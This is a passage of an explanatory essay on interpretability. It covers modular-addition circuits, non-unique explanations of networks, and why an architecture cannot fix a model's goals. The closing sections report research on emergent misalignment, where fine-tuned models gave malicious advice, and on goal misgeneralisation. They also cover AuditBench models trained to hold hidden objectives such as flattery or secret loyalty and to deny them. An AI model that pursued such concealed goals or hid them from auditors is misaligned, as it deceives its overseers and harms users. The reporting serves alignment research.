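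A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors for a network to use, but the network can still narrow down the answer with circles. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Two of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' Model A had frequencies 17 and 3. On the first, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. On the second, they differ by 20. The answer to 8 + 6 is 14, whose neighbours are 7 and 21 on the first circle and 53 and 34 on the second, so 14 is the only number in both groups.

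A few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If m frequencies chosen at random satisfy

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the correct logit leads every other by more than δm, where m is the largest value a logit can have. For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this requires four frequencies when n = 59 and eight when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, in plain networks and in transformers with either kind of attention.

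McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy across much of the range of training settings they used. When n = 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) report a multidimensional version of the theorem, for groups that amount to several additions modulo p done in parallel, in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*.

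This account is consistent with Zhong and colleagues. It describes the Clock and the Pizza as two ways to carry out one abstract plan, much as two programs can implement the same search method with different data structures. The plan is general enough to fit most solutions built from a few waves, so knowing that a particular network follows it still leaves much about that network unknown.

The network's design had a large effect on how many frequencies it learned. Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for n = 59. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

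### A disc or a torus?

The stronger challenge came in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same even in their geometry. They start from the finding that the input to a typical first-layer neuron, before ReLU, is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ set where on the circle the neuron responds most strongly to a and to b. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together carry just two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. Plotted for every question, these coordinates fill a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If the phases are independent, the neurons carry all four coordinates of E_a and E_b, which form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The questions 7 + 1 and 8 + 2 are separate points on the torus but both lie at the centre of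 the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and found a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation within a frequency, as in the Pizza network. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs: constant attention, ordinary attention, a plain network that adds the two embeddings, and one that concatenates them (places them end to end). Neurons mostly had matching phases in the first three designs, but in the fourth the phases varied widely and the result was a torus. On one statistical measure of how the phases differed, the two attention designs were 0.07 apart, while the concatenating design was 0.63 from constant attention and 0.57 from ordinary attention.

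A disc can also produce logits that look like a Clock's. Yip and colleagues found this in supposed Pizza networks, which used circles of doubled frequency to compensate on nearly opposite input pairs. Logits that hardly depend on a − b are therefore weak evidence that a network uses a Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", but their evidence for this is weaker. The theorem that excludes the Clock assumes neurons of the form above, in which attention has not yet multiplied anything. Yet their appendix reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends on a + b, which requires multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' measures, especially gradient symmetricity, still separated the two attention designs on average, although the ranges overlapped. The 703 networks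 were also trained differently, with small batches and a different form of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract from the same group, makes the more moderate claim that both designs contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later on.

Papers from 2026 give different accounts. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, still treats the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* starts from the torus and uses it to predict which small changes to the embeddings will cause a network to make errors. The most effective changes targeted the frequencies the network uses, and an attack on one network worked on another to the extent that the two shared frequencies. Two networks can therefore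 follow the same abstract algorithm and still fail on different inputs.

### What the architecture could have predicted

The output of the network that adds its embeddings depends only on E_a + E_b, so swapping a and b cannot change it. The architecture alone therefore makes its gradient symmetricity exactly 100%, even with random weights. Model A has nearly the same architecture, except that a connection also passes on the second number's embedding separately, so its score of 99.4% is weak evidence about what it learned.

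Once training has produced circles, the Pizza's extra factor follows too. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y equals cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y. He, Wang and colleagues show that the weakness remains even in an idealised network that uses every frequency. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, its logits peak at the correct answer, 14, but also have false peaks half as high at 16 (twice 8) and 12 (twice 6).

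In He, Wang and colleagues' analysis, the random initial weights decide which frequency a neuron learns. Each neuron starts with a mix of frequencies, and the one that comes to dominate during training usually began with a large amplitude and well-aligned phases. The architecture does not predict the circles or their frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves related results for other groups. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

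Concatenation affects the geometry, but its effect is harder to predict. The first layer of a concatenating network computes A·E_a + B·E_b, with separate matrices A and B. Setting A = B is equivalent to adding the embeddings, so this network could have formed a disc, but training typically led to a torus. Likewise, ordinary attention can reproduce constant attention and can also multiply, so its algebra allows a Pizza, a Clock or a mixture.

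Even a complete list of the functions a design can compute would not be enough to predict what training finds, because the way the design arranges its weights can also affect the result. In one of their smaller experiments, Zhong and colleagues tested a network that adds its embeddings but looks up a and b in separate tables. At the sizes they used, this network can compute the same functions as the concatenating one, because in both designs each hidden neuron can receive any chosen number for each value of a and any chosen number for each value of b. But it behaved much like the ordinary adding network and quite unlike the concatenating one.

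A network's design can also change how quickly it generalises. Yildirim trained transformers on 30% of the questions for p = 113, a setting that normally leads to grokking. Constant attention removed the delay before generalisation, and so did forcing the network's internal vectors to have length 1. But no network with the length constraint generalised within the training time when the task was to combine permutations of five objects, where order matters. Adding the embeddings would be worse still for that task, because a network that receives only their sum must give the same answer in either order.

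Large language models may not learn any of these one-step procedures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles cyclic quantities with periods such as 7, 12 and 24. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum and then converts it to the right period. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to 2, for February. A transformer can do modular addition in one step, so the architecture allows both methods. Training on text probably favoured the two-step method because the model could reuse an addition mechanism that it also uses for other tasks.

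## Why can the wiring not identify features and circuits?

A network's diagram shows its neurons, layers and attention heads, but the design does not guarantee that each of these parts does one identifiable job. A reader therefore cannot rely on finding the network's features and circuits by examining the parts one at a time. The networks that learned modular addition represented the numbers as points on circles, and no part of the architecture corresponds to a circle. Researchers found the circles by studying the weights, but even the complete weights can be consistent with several explanations.

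### The same function in another basis

Consider the earlier two-pixel image passing through two linear layers that each copy their input. If the pixels have brightness 10 and 4, the hidden values between the layers are also 10 and 4. The first layer could instead output the sum and the difference, 14 and 6, and the second could output half the sum and half the difference of those values, which gives 10 and 4 again. The network computes the same function as before, but its hidden values now represent overall brightness and contrast instead of individual pixels.

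The same trick works for any two linear maps in a row. If M is an invertible matrix, then

W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

so M can rearrange the hidden values in any way that M⁻¹ can undo. A nonlinear step between the two maps removes most of this freedom, because M would have to pass through it unchanged. ReLU does not allow M to mix neurons. For the values 1 and −1, for example, the ReLU of the sum is 0, but the sum of the ReLUs is 1. Two kinds of change remain. One can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

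*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists such symmetries for common architectures. Transformers have many of the unrestricted kind. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector with key vectors, which are all linear functions of the head's input, with no nonlinear step before the comparison. If these vectors have 64 entries, M can be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, with 4,096 numbers to choose. The third entry of a query therefore has no meaning of its own. The product of the query and key matrices is the same for every M, so claims about what the head compares should be about that product.

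Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways to change a tanh network's weights without changing its function. ReLU networks can have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for both b = 0 and b = −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other. In experiments, these extra symmetries were less common in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

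### More features than neurons

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but this does not guarantee that each neuron in a ReLU layer stands for one feature. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Three features can share two numbers if their directions are arrows of length 1 at 120° to each other:

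(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can find out which features are active by taking the dot product of the stored vector with each arrow and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active together, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is the right pair at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together. The architecture has two numbers at this point whether training stores two features or three. With three, the first number alone isn't enough to tell the second feature from the third.

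A circuit can also span several layers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) points out that a computation can often be spread over more layers or squeezed into fewer, which makes depth partly an implementation choice. The induction circuit, a well-known circuit in language models, uses attention heads in two layers. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marta Kovács" and has just reached "Marta" again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each word with the word before it. A head in a later layer then locates "Kovács", the word marked "Marta", and copies it as the prediction. Neither head could do this alone, and a network with the same architecture but different weights need not contain the circuit.

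### Would labelled parts help?

A designer could build a model from parts with meaningful names. The puzzle network HRM had one module intended for planning and another for details, but what each stored depended on the task. Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that a model often looks understandable more because of its names than because of its structure.

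The essay's example is a causal diagram with five nodes. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram's mathematics does not depend on the labels that make it seem easy to interpret. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's productivity. If the labels were random strings, someone would have to work out what each node corresponds to in the world. Wentworth sees this as the same problem as working out what a neuron responds to.

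The unlabelled diagram still carries some information. For any fixed season, its second and third nodes vary independently, whatever they stand for. A reader commenting on the essay adds that a model with five unlabelled parameters is much easier to decipher than one with 5,000. Structure can therefore make interpretation considerably easier, but a label is a hypothesis about what a part does, and someone still has to test it against the part's behaviour.

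### 45,543 readings of one small network

Researchers who have a network's weights can run parts of the network separately or change its activations and observe the effect. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for an exhaustive search.

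Researchers first looked for circuits by deleting neurons and connections in every possible combination and keeping whatever still computed XOR perfectly, which gave 85 circuits. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The same neuron can be read as two different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we treat any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5 instead. Part of the ambiguity comes from reducing the activation to two values, since it is the number of inputs that are 1.

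Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Run the network on two different inputs.
2. Choose the activations that supposedly hold some intermediate result of the algorithm, and copy them from the second run into the first.
3. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

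They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed every such test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The tests were easy to pass because the networks were much larger than their task required and XOR has only four input combinations. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

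### Matching any algorithm to any network

To do an interchange intervention, a researcher has to specify where the network stores each intermediate result. The strictest option is to assign each result to particular neurons. Since features often don't line up with neurons, researchers usually allow a linear change of basis first. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if this "alignment map" can be any invertible function.

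They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, for interventions with values that arise from actual inputs, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's intermediate results in the right order.
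- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the alignment map itself can calculate the algorithm's intermediate results. It can do this because, by the second condition, the activations identify the input. The map then puts the results in separate coordinates. After an intervention, the inverse map must return activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition ensures that such activations exist. A perfect match of this kind is therefore no evidence that the network itself calculates the intermediate results.

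Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They used Pythia language models and a task in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to answer "Juana". With a flexible alignment map, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly matched even models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

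When the maps were restricted to linear ones, the algorithm matched the largest model well only after training, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. But there is strong evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so part of the match may still come from the maps themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features, but they have no general rule for how complex a map should be.

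Testing the map on new data also helps, because success on new kinds of input is better evidence about the network than a perfect score on familiar ones. The flexible map did badly when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit it. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from examples or that the learned map will work on new ones.

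### Which neurons change the answer?

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested whether pretrained language models have the same problem, using questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The main character is Simba, and Scar killed his father. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a much larger model changed its answer from Scar to Simba.

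Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For a question about The Lion King, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer (3 of 10 for Qwen3, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma).

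These subsets needn't be separate mechanisms, and may exist only because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the correct answer by 1. If that preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons reverse it, so the 12 neurons contain three non-overlapping groups that can each do so. If it starts at 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the preference was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. He chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is exploratory.

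A group of neurons can also affect the answer without carrying information about the question. In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city. Comparing these neurons with random ones would not have revealed this.

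The study covers small models, at most 11 questions per model, and 12 preselected neurons at a time. It does not recover complete circuits. Yavuz also cites 2026 work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour.

### Representations or cosets?

Researchers disagreed about small networks that combine permutations, even though they knew all the weights and understood the task completely. There are 120 permutations of five objects. Each network receives two of them, a and b, and has to identify ab, the result of applying b and then a. It has separate embeddings for a and b, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and an output layer that scores all 120 candidates.

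Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. In the four-dimensional "standard" representation, the trace is the number of objects left in place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4 because abc⁻¹ leaves all five objects in place. Any other permutation moves at least two objects, so wrong candidates score at most 2.

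Several results seemed to support this explanation. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the standard representation and the one-dimensional sign representation together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number required for these two representations. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to the matrix of ab in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

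Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Most neurons took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole set of permutations called a coset, such as all those that send object 1 to place 5.

Consider a neuron that tests whether ab sends object 1 to place 5. First b sends the object to some place m. Then a sends whatever is in some place k to place 5. So ab sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. To compare them, the neuron gives the five places the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and computes

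ReLU(v(k) − v(m))

If k = m, this is 0. If k = 1 and m = 2, it is 2, and the output layer lowers the scores of all candidates that send object 1 to place 5. If k = 2 and m = 1, ReLU turns −2 into 0, so this neuron doesn't detect the mismatch, but another with the signs reversed can. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can find the answer by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

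The scores alone are poor evidence for either account, because the number of these cosets that ab and c share is the number of objects they send to the same place, which is the standard trace plus 1. Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the networks. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy was 100% and the loss fell. The coset account explains this, because the absolute value detects mismatches in both directions, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. The researchers also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, whose matrices are the numbers 1 and −1.

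### An attempt to decide by proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Each neuron was constant on cosets and belonged to a single irreducible representation. The coset account alone would allow any five values for the places, but the standard representation requires them to sum to zero, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do.

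Neither account had explained how the neurons work together. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, all 25 combinations of object and place use the same five values. For the standard representation, their formula for the score of a candidate c then reduces to

constant − Σᵢ ReLU(v(kᵢ) − v(b(i)))

where b(i) is the place to which b sends object i, and kᵢ is the place from which a would send it on to c(i). For the correct answer, kᵢ = b(i) for all five objects, so nothing is subtracted. For a wrong answer, the kᵢ are the same five places in a different order. If the five values are all different, the differences sum to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. The mismatches that individual neurons miss do no harm.

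To test this account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program constructs an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead over the next-highest score. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The idealised network is symmetric, so checking one pair of inputs establishes the lead for all 14,400. The whole proof took about a third as long as trying every pair.

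Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but nothing useful for about half. Many of those failures occurred because the five values varied between neurons or some of the 25 combinations were missing. A similar program based on the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues do not regard that as strong evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

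They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes the test has less support than it seems to if a wrong one would also have passed.

Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks differing only in their random seeds learned different sets of representations. The standard representation was much more common than another four-dimensional one, although their matrices are the same size. The proof approach helps explain this difference, because the standard representation needs only 25 neurons in Wu and colleagues' circuit and the other needs 100. This accounts for a tendency, but one still has to look at a particular network's weights to know which representations it has learned.

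### Unique up to what?

Perhaps researchers should not expect a single explanation. A network's function determines its weights at best up to changes, such as reordering neurons, that leave the function the same. Explanations could be unique in the same sense, up to differences that don't matter. The Clock and Pizza algorithms may be two versions of one plan for modular addition, and explanations based on cosets and on representations turned out to describe the same neurons.

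Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Gauderis and colleagues, for example, propose choosing the shortest faithful description. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, however, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

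The purpose of an explanation determines which differences between circuits matter. Someone who only wants to predict the output can treat two circuits that both compute XOR as interchangeable, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting neurons has to distinguish them, because deleting a neuron in one may leave the other intact.

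## Why can an architecture not reveal a model's goals?

Two networks with different circuits can behave identically, and a goal concerns behaviour. Here, a model's goal means a compact description of what its behaviour tends to bring about, including in situations unlike its training. For example, "it goes to the coin" describes a game-playing model's goal if that description correctly predicts where the model will go in levels it has never played.

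MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify this idea by measuring how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some level of skill, than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse can turn left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that turns at random scores 0. One that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

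Researchers disagree about whether networks have goals in a stronger sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes the interpretationist view, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says there is no strong evidence that language models have the agency people attribute to them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that even the predictive kind of goal is not objective. A mouse might be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry, and the observer decides which of these to test. Whichever view is right, a developer still needs to know what a model will do in new situations.

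### Reversing every preference

Take a policy, a network that chooses actions, and suppose it ends in a linear layer. This layer multiplies the last hidden values h by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives each action a score:

scores = Wh + b

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. If approaching a coin scores 2, waiting scores 0 and retreating scores −2, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Replacing W with −W and b with −b changes the sign of every score for every input, which reverses the ranking of the actions. In this example, the policy would then approach the coin about 2% of the time and retreat about 87% of the time.

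The negated weights are another setting of the same architecture, so a guarantee that holds for all weights holds for both policies and can't be used to tell them apart. Building in a symmetry doesn't help, because if f satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x), then so does −f. The argument assumes that the designer has not restricted the signs of the last layer's weights. Some language models reuse their input embeddings as the last layer, so negating that layer would also change how they process the input. In those models, one can usually negate the scaling weights just before the last layer instead.

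A reversed policy is not necessarily good at pursuing the opposite goal. The mouse that always turned towards the cheese will avoid it, but in a large maze, taking the least favoured action at every step might only press the mouse against a wall. A reversed language model would keep choosing unlikely tokens and write gibberish. So the argument proves that the architecture does not fix the direction of a model's preferences. Experiments are needed to find out whether one architecture can support competent models with different goals.

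Behaviour can also leave a model's goals ambiguous. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score, 0.69, as one that always finds it, although they describe a correction that would make the avoiding mouse's score negative. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete description of a policy fits more than one combination of reward and planning method. A mouse that reaches the cheese may like cheese and plan well, or dislike cheese and plan as badly as possible. Preferring simple explanations does not settle which account is right. Both predict the same actions, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to know more than what the mouse will do.

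### The loss is outside the trained network

The categorical description of learning places the objective outside the model. In *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024) draw supervised training as a diagram of connected boxes for the model, the loss map, the learning rate and the optimiser. Each box is a lens, with a forward part that passes on values and a backward part that passes back corrections. The model box contains the parametric map f: P × X → Y. The loss map compares the model's output with the correct answer, and the optimiser connects to the model's weights.

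Here is one step for the model f(p, x) = p·x, with p = 1:

1. The training example is x = 2, with correct answer 6. The model outputs 2.
2. The loss is half the squared error, ½(2 − 6)² = 8.
3. The backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to p, which is (2 − 6)·2 = −8.
4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves p to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the output rises to 3.6.

Changing the sign in the last step gives gradient ascent. The weight becomes 0.2, the output falls to 0.4, and repeating the step keeps making the model worse. The model box is the same in both cases. Cruttwell and colleagues emphasise that the four components can vary independently and different datasets make the weights change in different ways during training.

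After training, the developer keeps the weights θ* and can discard the loss map, the learning rate and the optimiser. The remaining function f(θ*, ·) need not contain any representation of the loss. Training found weights that gave a low loss on the training examples. If another outcome always accompanied a low loss on those examples, weights that bring about that outcome would have done just as well. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

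### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right and only the coin earned a reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills in the new situation but used them for something other than the intended goal.

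Such an agent often gets the coin by accident. In a later version of the test, *CoinRun* (2023), a policy that ignored the coin collected it 55.5% of the time. The standard trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, possibly because it had learned to avoid dying or getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the goal without redesigning the network. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent still learned to go for coins anywhere.

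Even in one training run, two parts of an agent can learn different proxies for the coin. The agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made this wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

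### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents, all with the same convolutional architecture and learning algorithm, to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal throughout training, and the other 96 switched to a second goal halfway. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

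The agents' choices were coherent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. These scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had goals in the predictive sense, although training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Their goals depended on their training history.

To predict these goals, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training adjusts the features of the current goal until the object reaches a fixed value. Suppose that value is 2, all features start at 0, and they are equally easy to learn:

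| Stage | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on a black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In this simplified case, the agent's most recent goal was the black cross, but it would still prefer the red one. Training never lowered the value the agent placed on red, and because the agent already valued crosses, the second stage added less value to black. If the two stages were swapped, the agent would prefer the black cross.

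In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model predicted the preferences of 298 agents well from their training histories, using 57 constants shared across all of them. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also worked for those with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The study used one kind of maze and one random seed per agent.

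The architecture probably had some influence. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to a known tendency of convolutional networks. But colour mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent that had learned to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

### Language models that changed their conduct

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as about 20% of answers for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1.

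Whether fine-tuning makes a model misaligned depends on the answers in the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either good or bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance. Only the copies trained on bad advice became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues also suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on just 200 harmless examples.

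They attribute the effect to a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. If Li and colleagues are right, "it wants to do harm" is a poor description of such a model's goal, because the harmfulness fades on prompts unlike the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could likewise predict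 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. The model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time when they updated all the weights, and 3.4% of the time when they used low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes to each weight matrix to a simple form. The two methods also used different learning rates, so the restriction may not be the only cause. These experiments do not settle why emergent misalignment occurs, but the architecture cannot explain why two copies that share it behave differently.

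In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained one set of starting weights into opposite behaviours. They first taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. Rewarding correct answers to A questions made the model answer as Alice, so its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. Rewarding correct answers to B questions made it answer as Bob. The researchers built this conflict into the model, so the result is not evidence of how often such reversals happen in ordinary training.

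### Hidden objectives for auditors to find

Researchers also train models to have secret objectives so that they can test methods for finding them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

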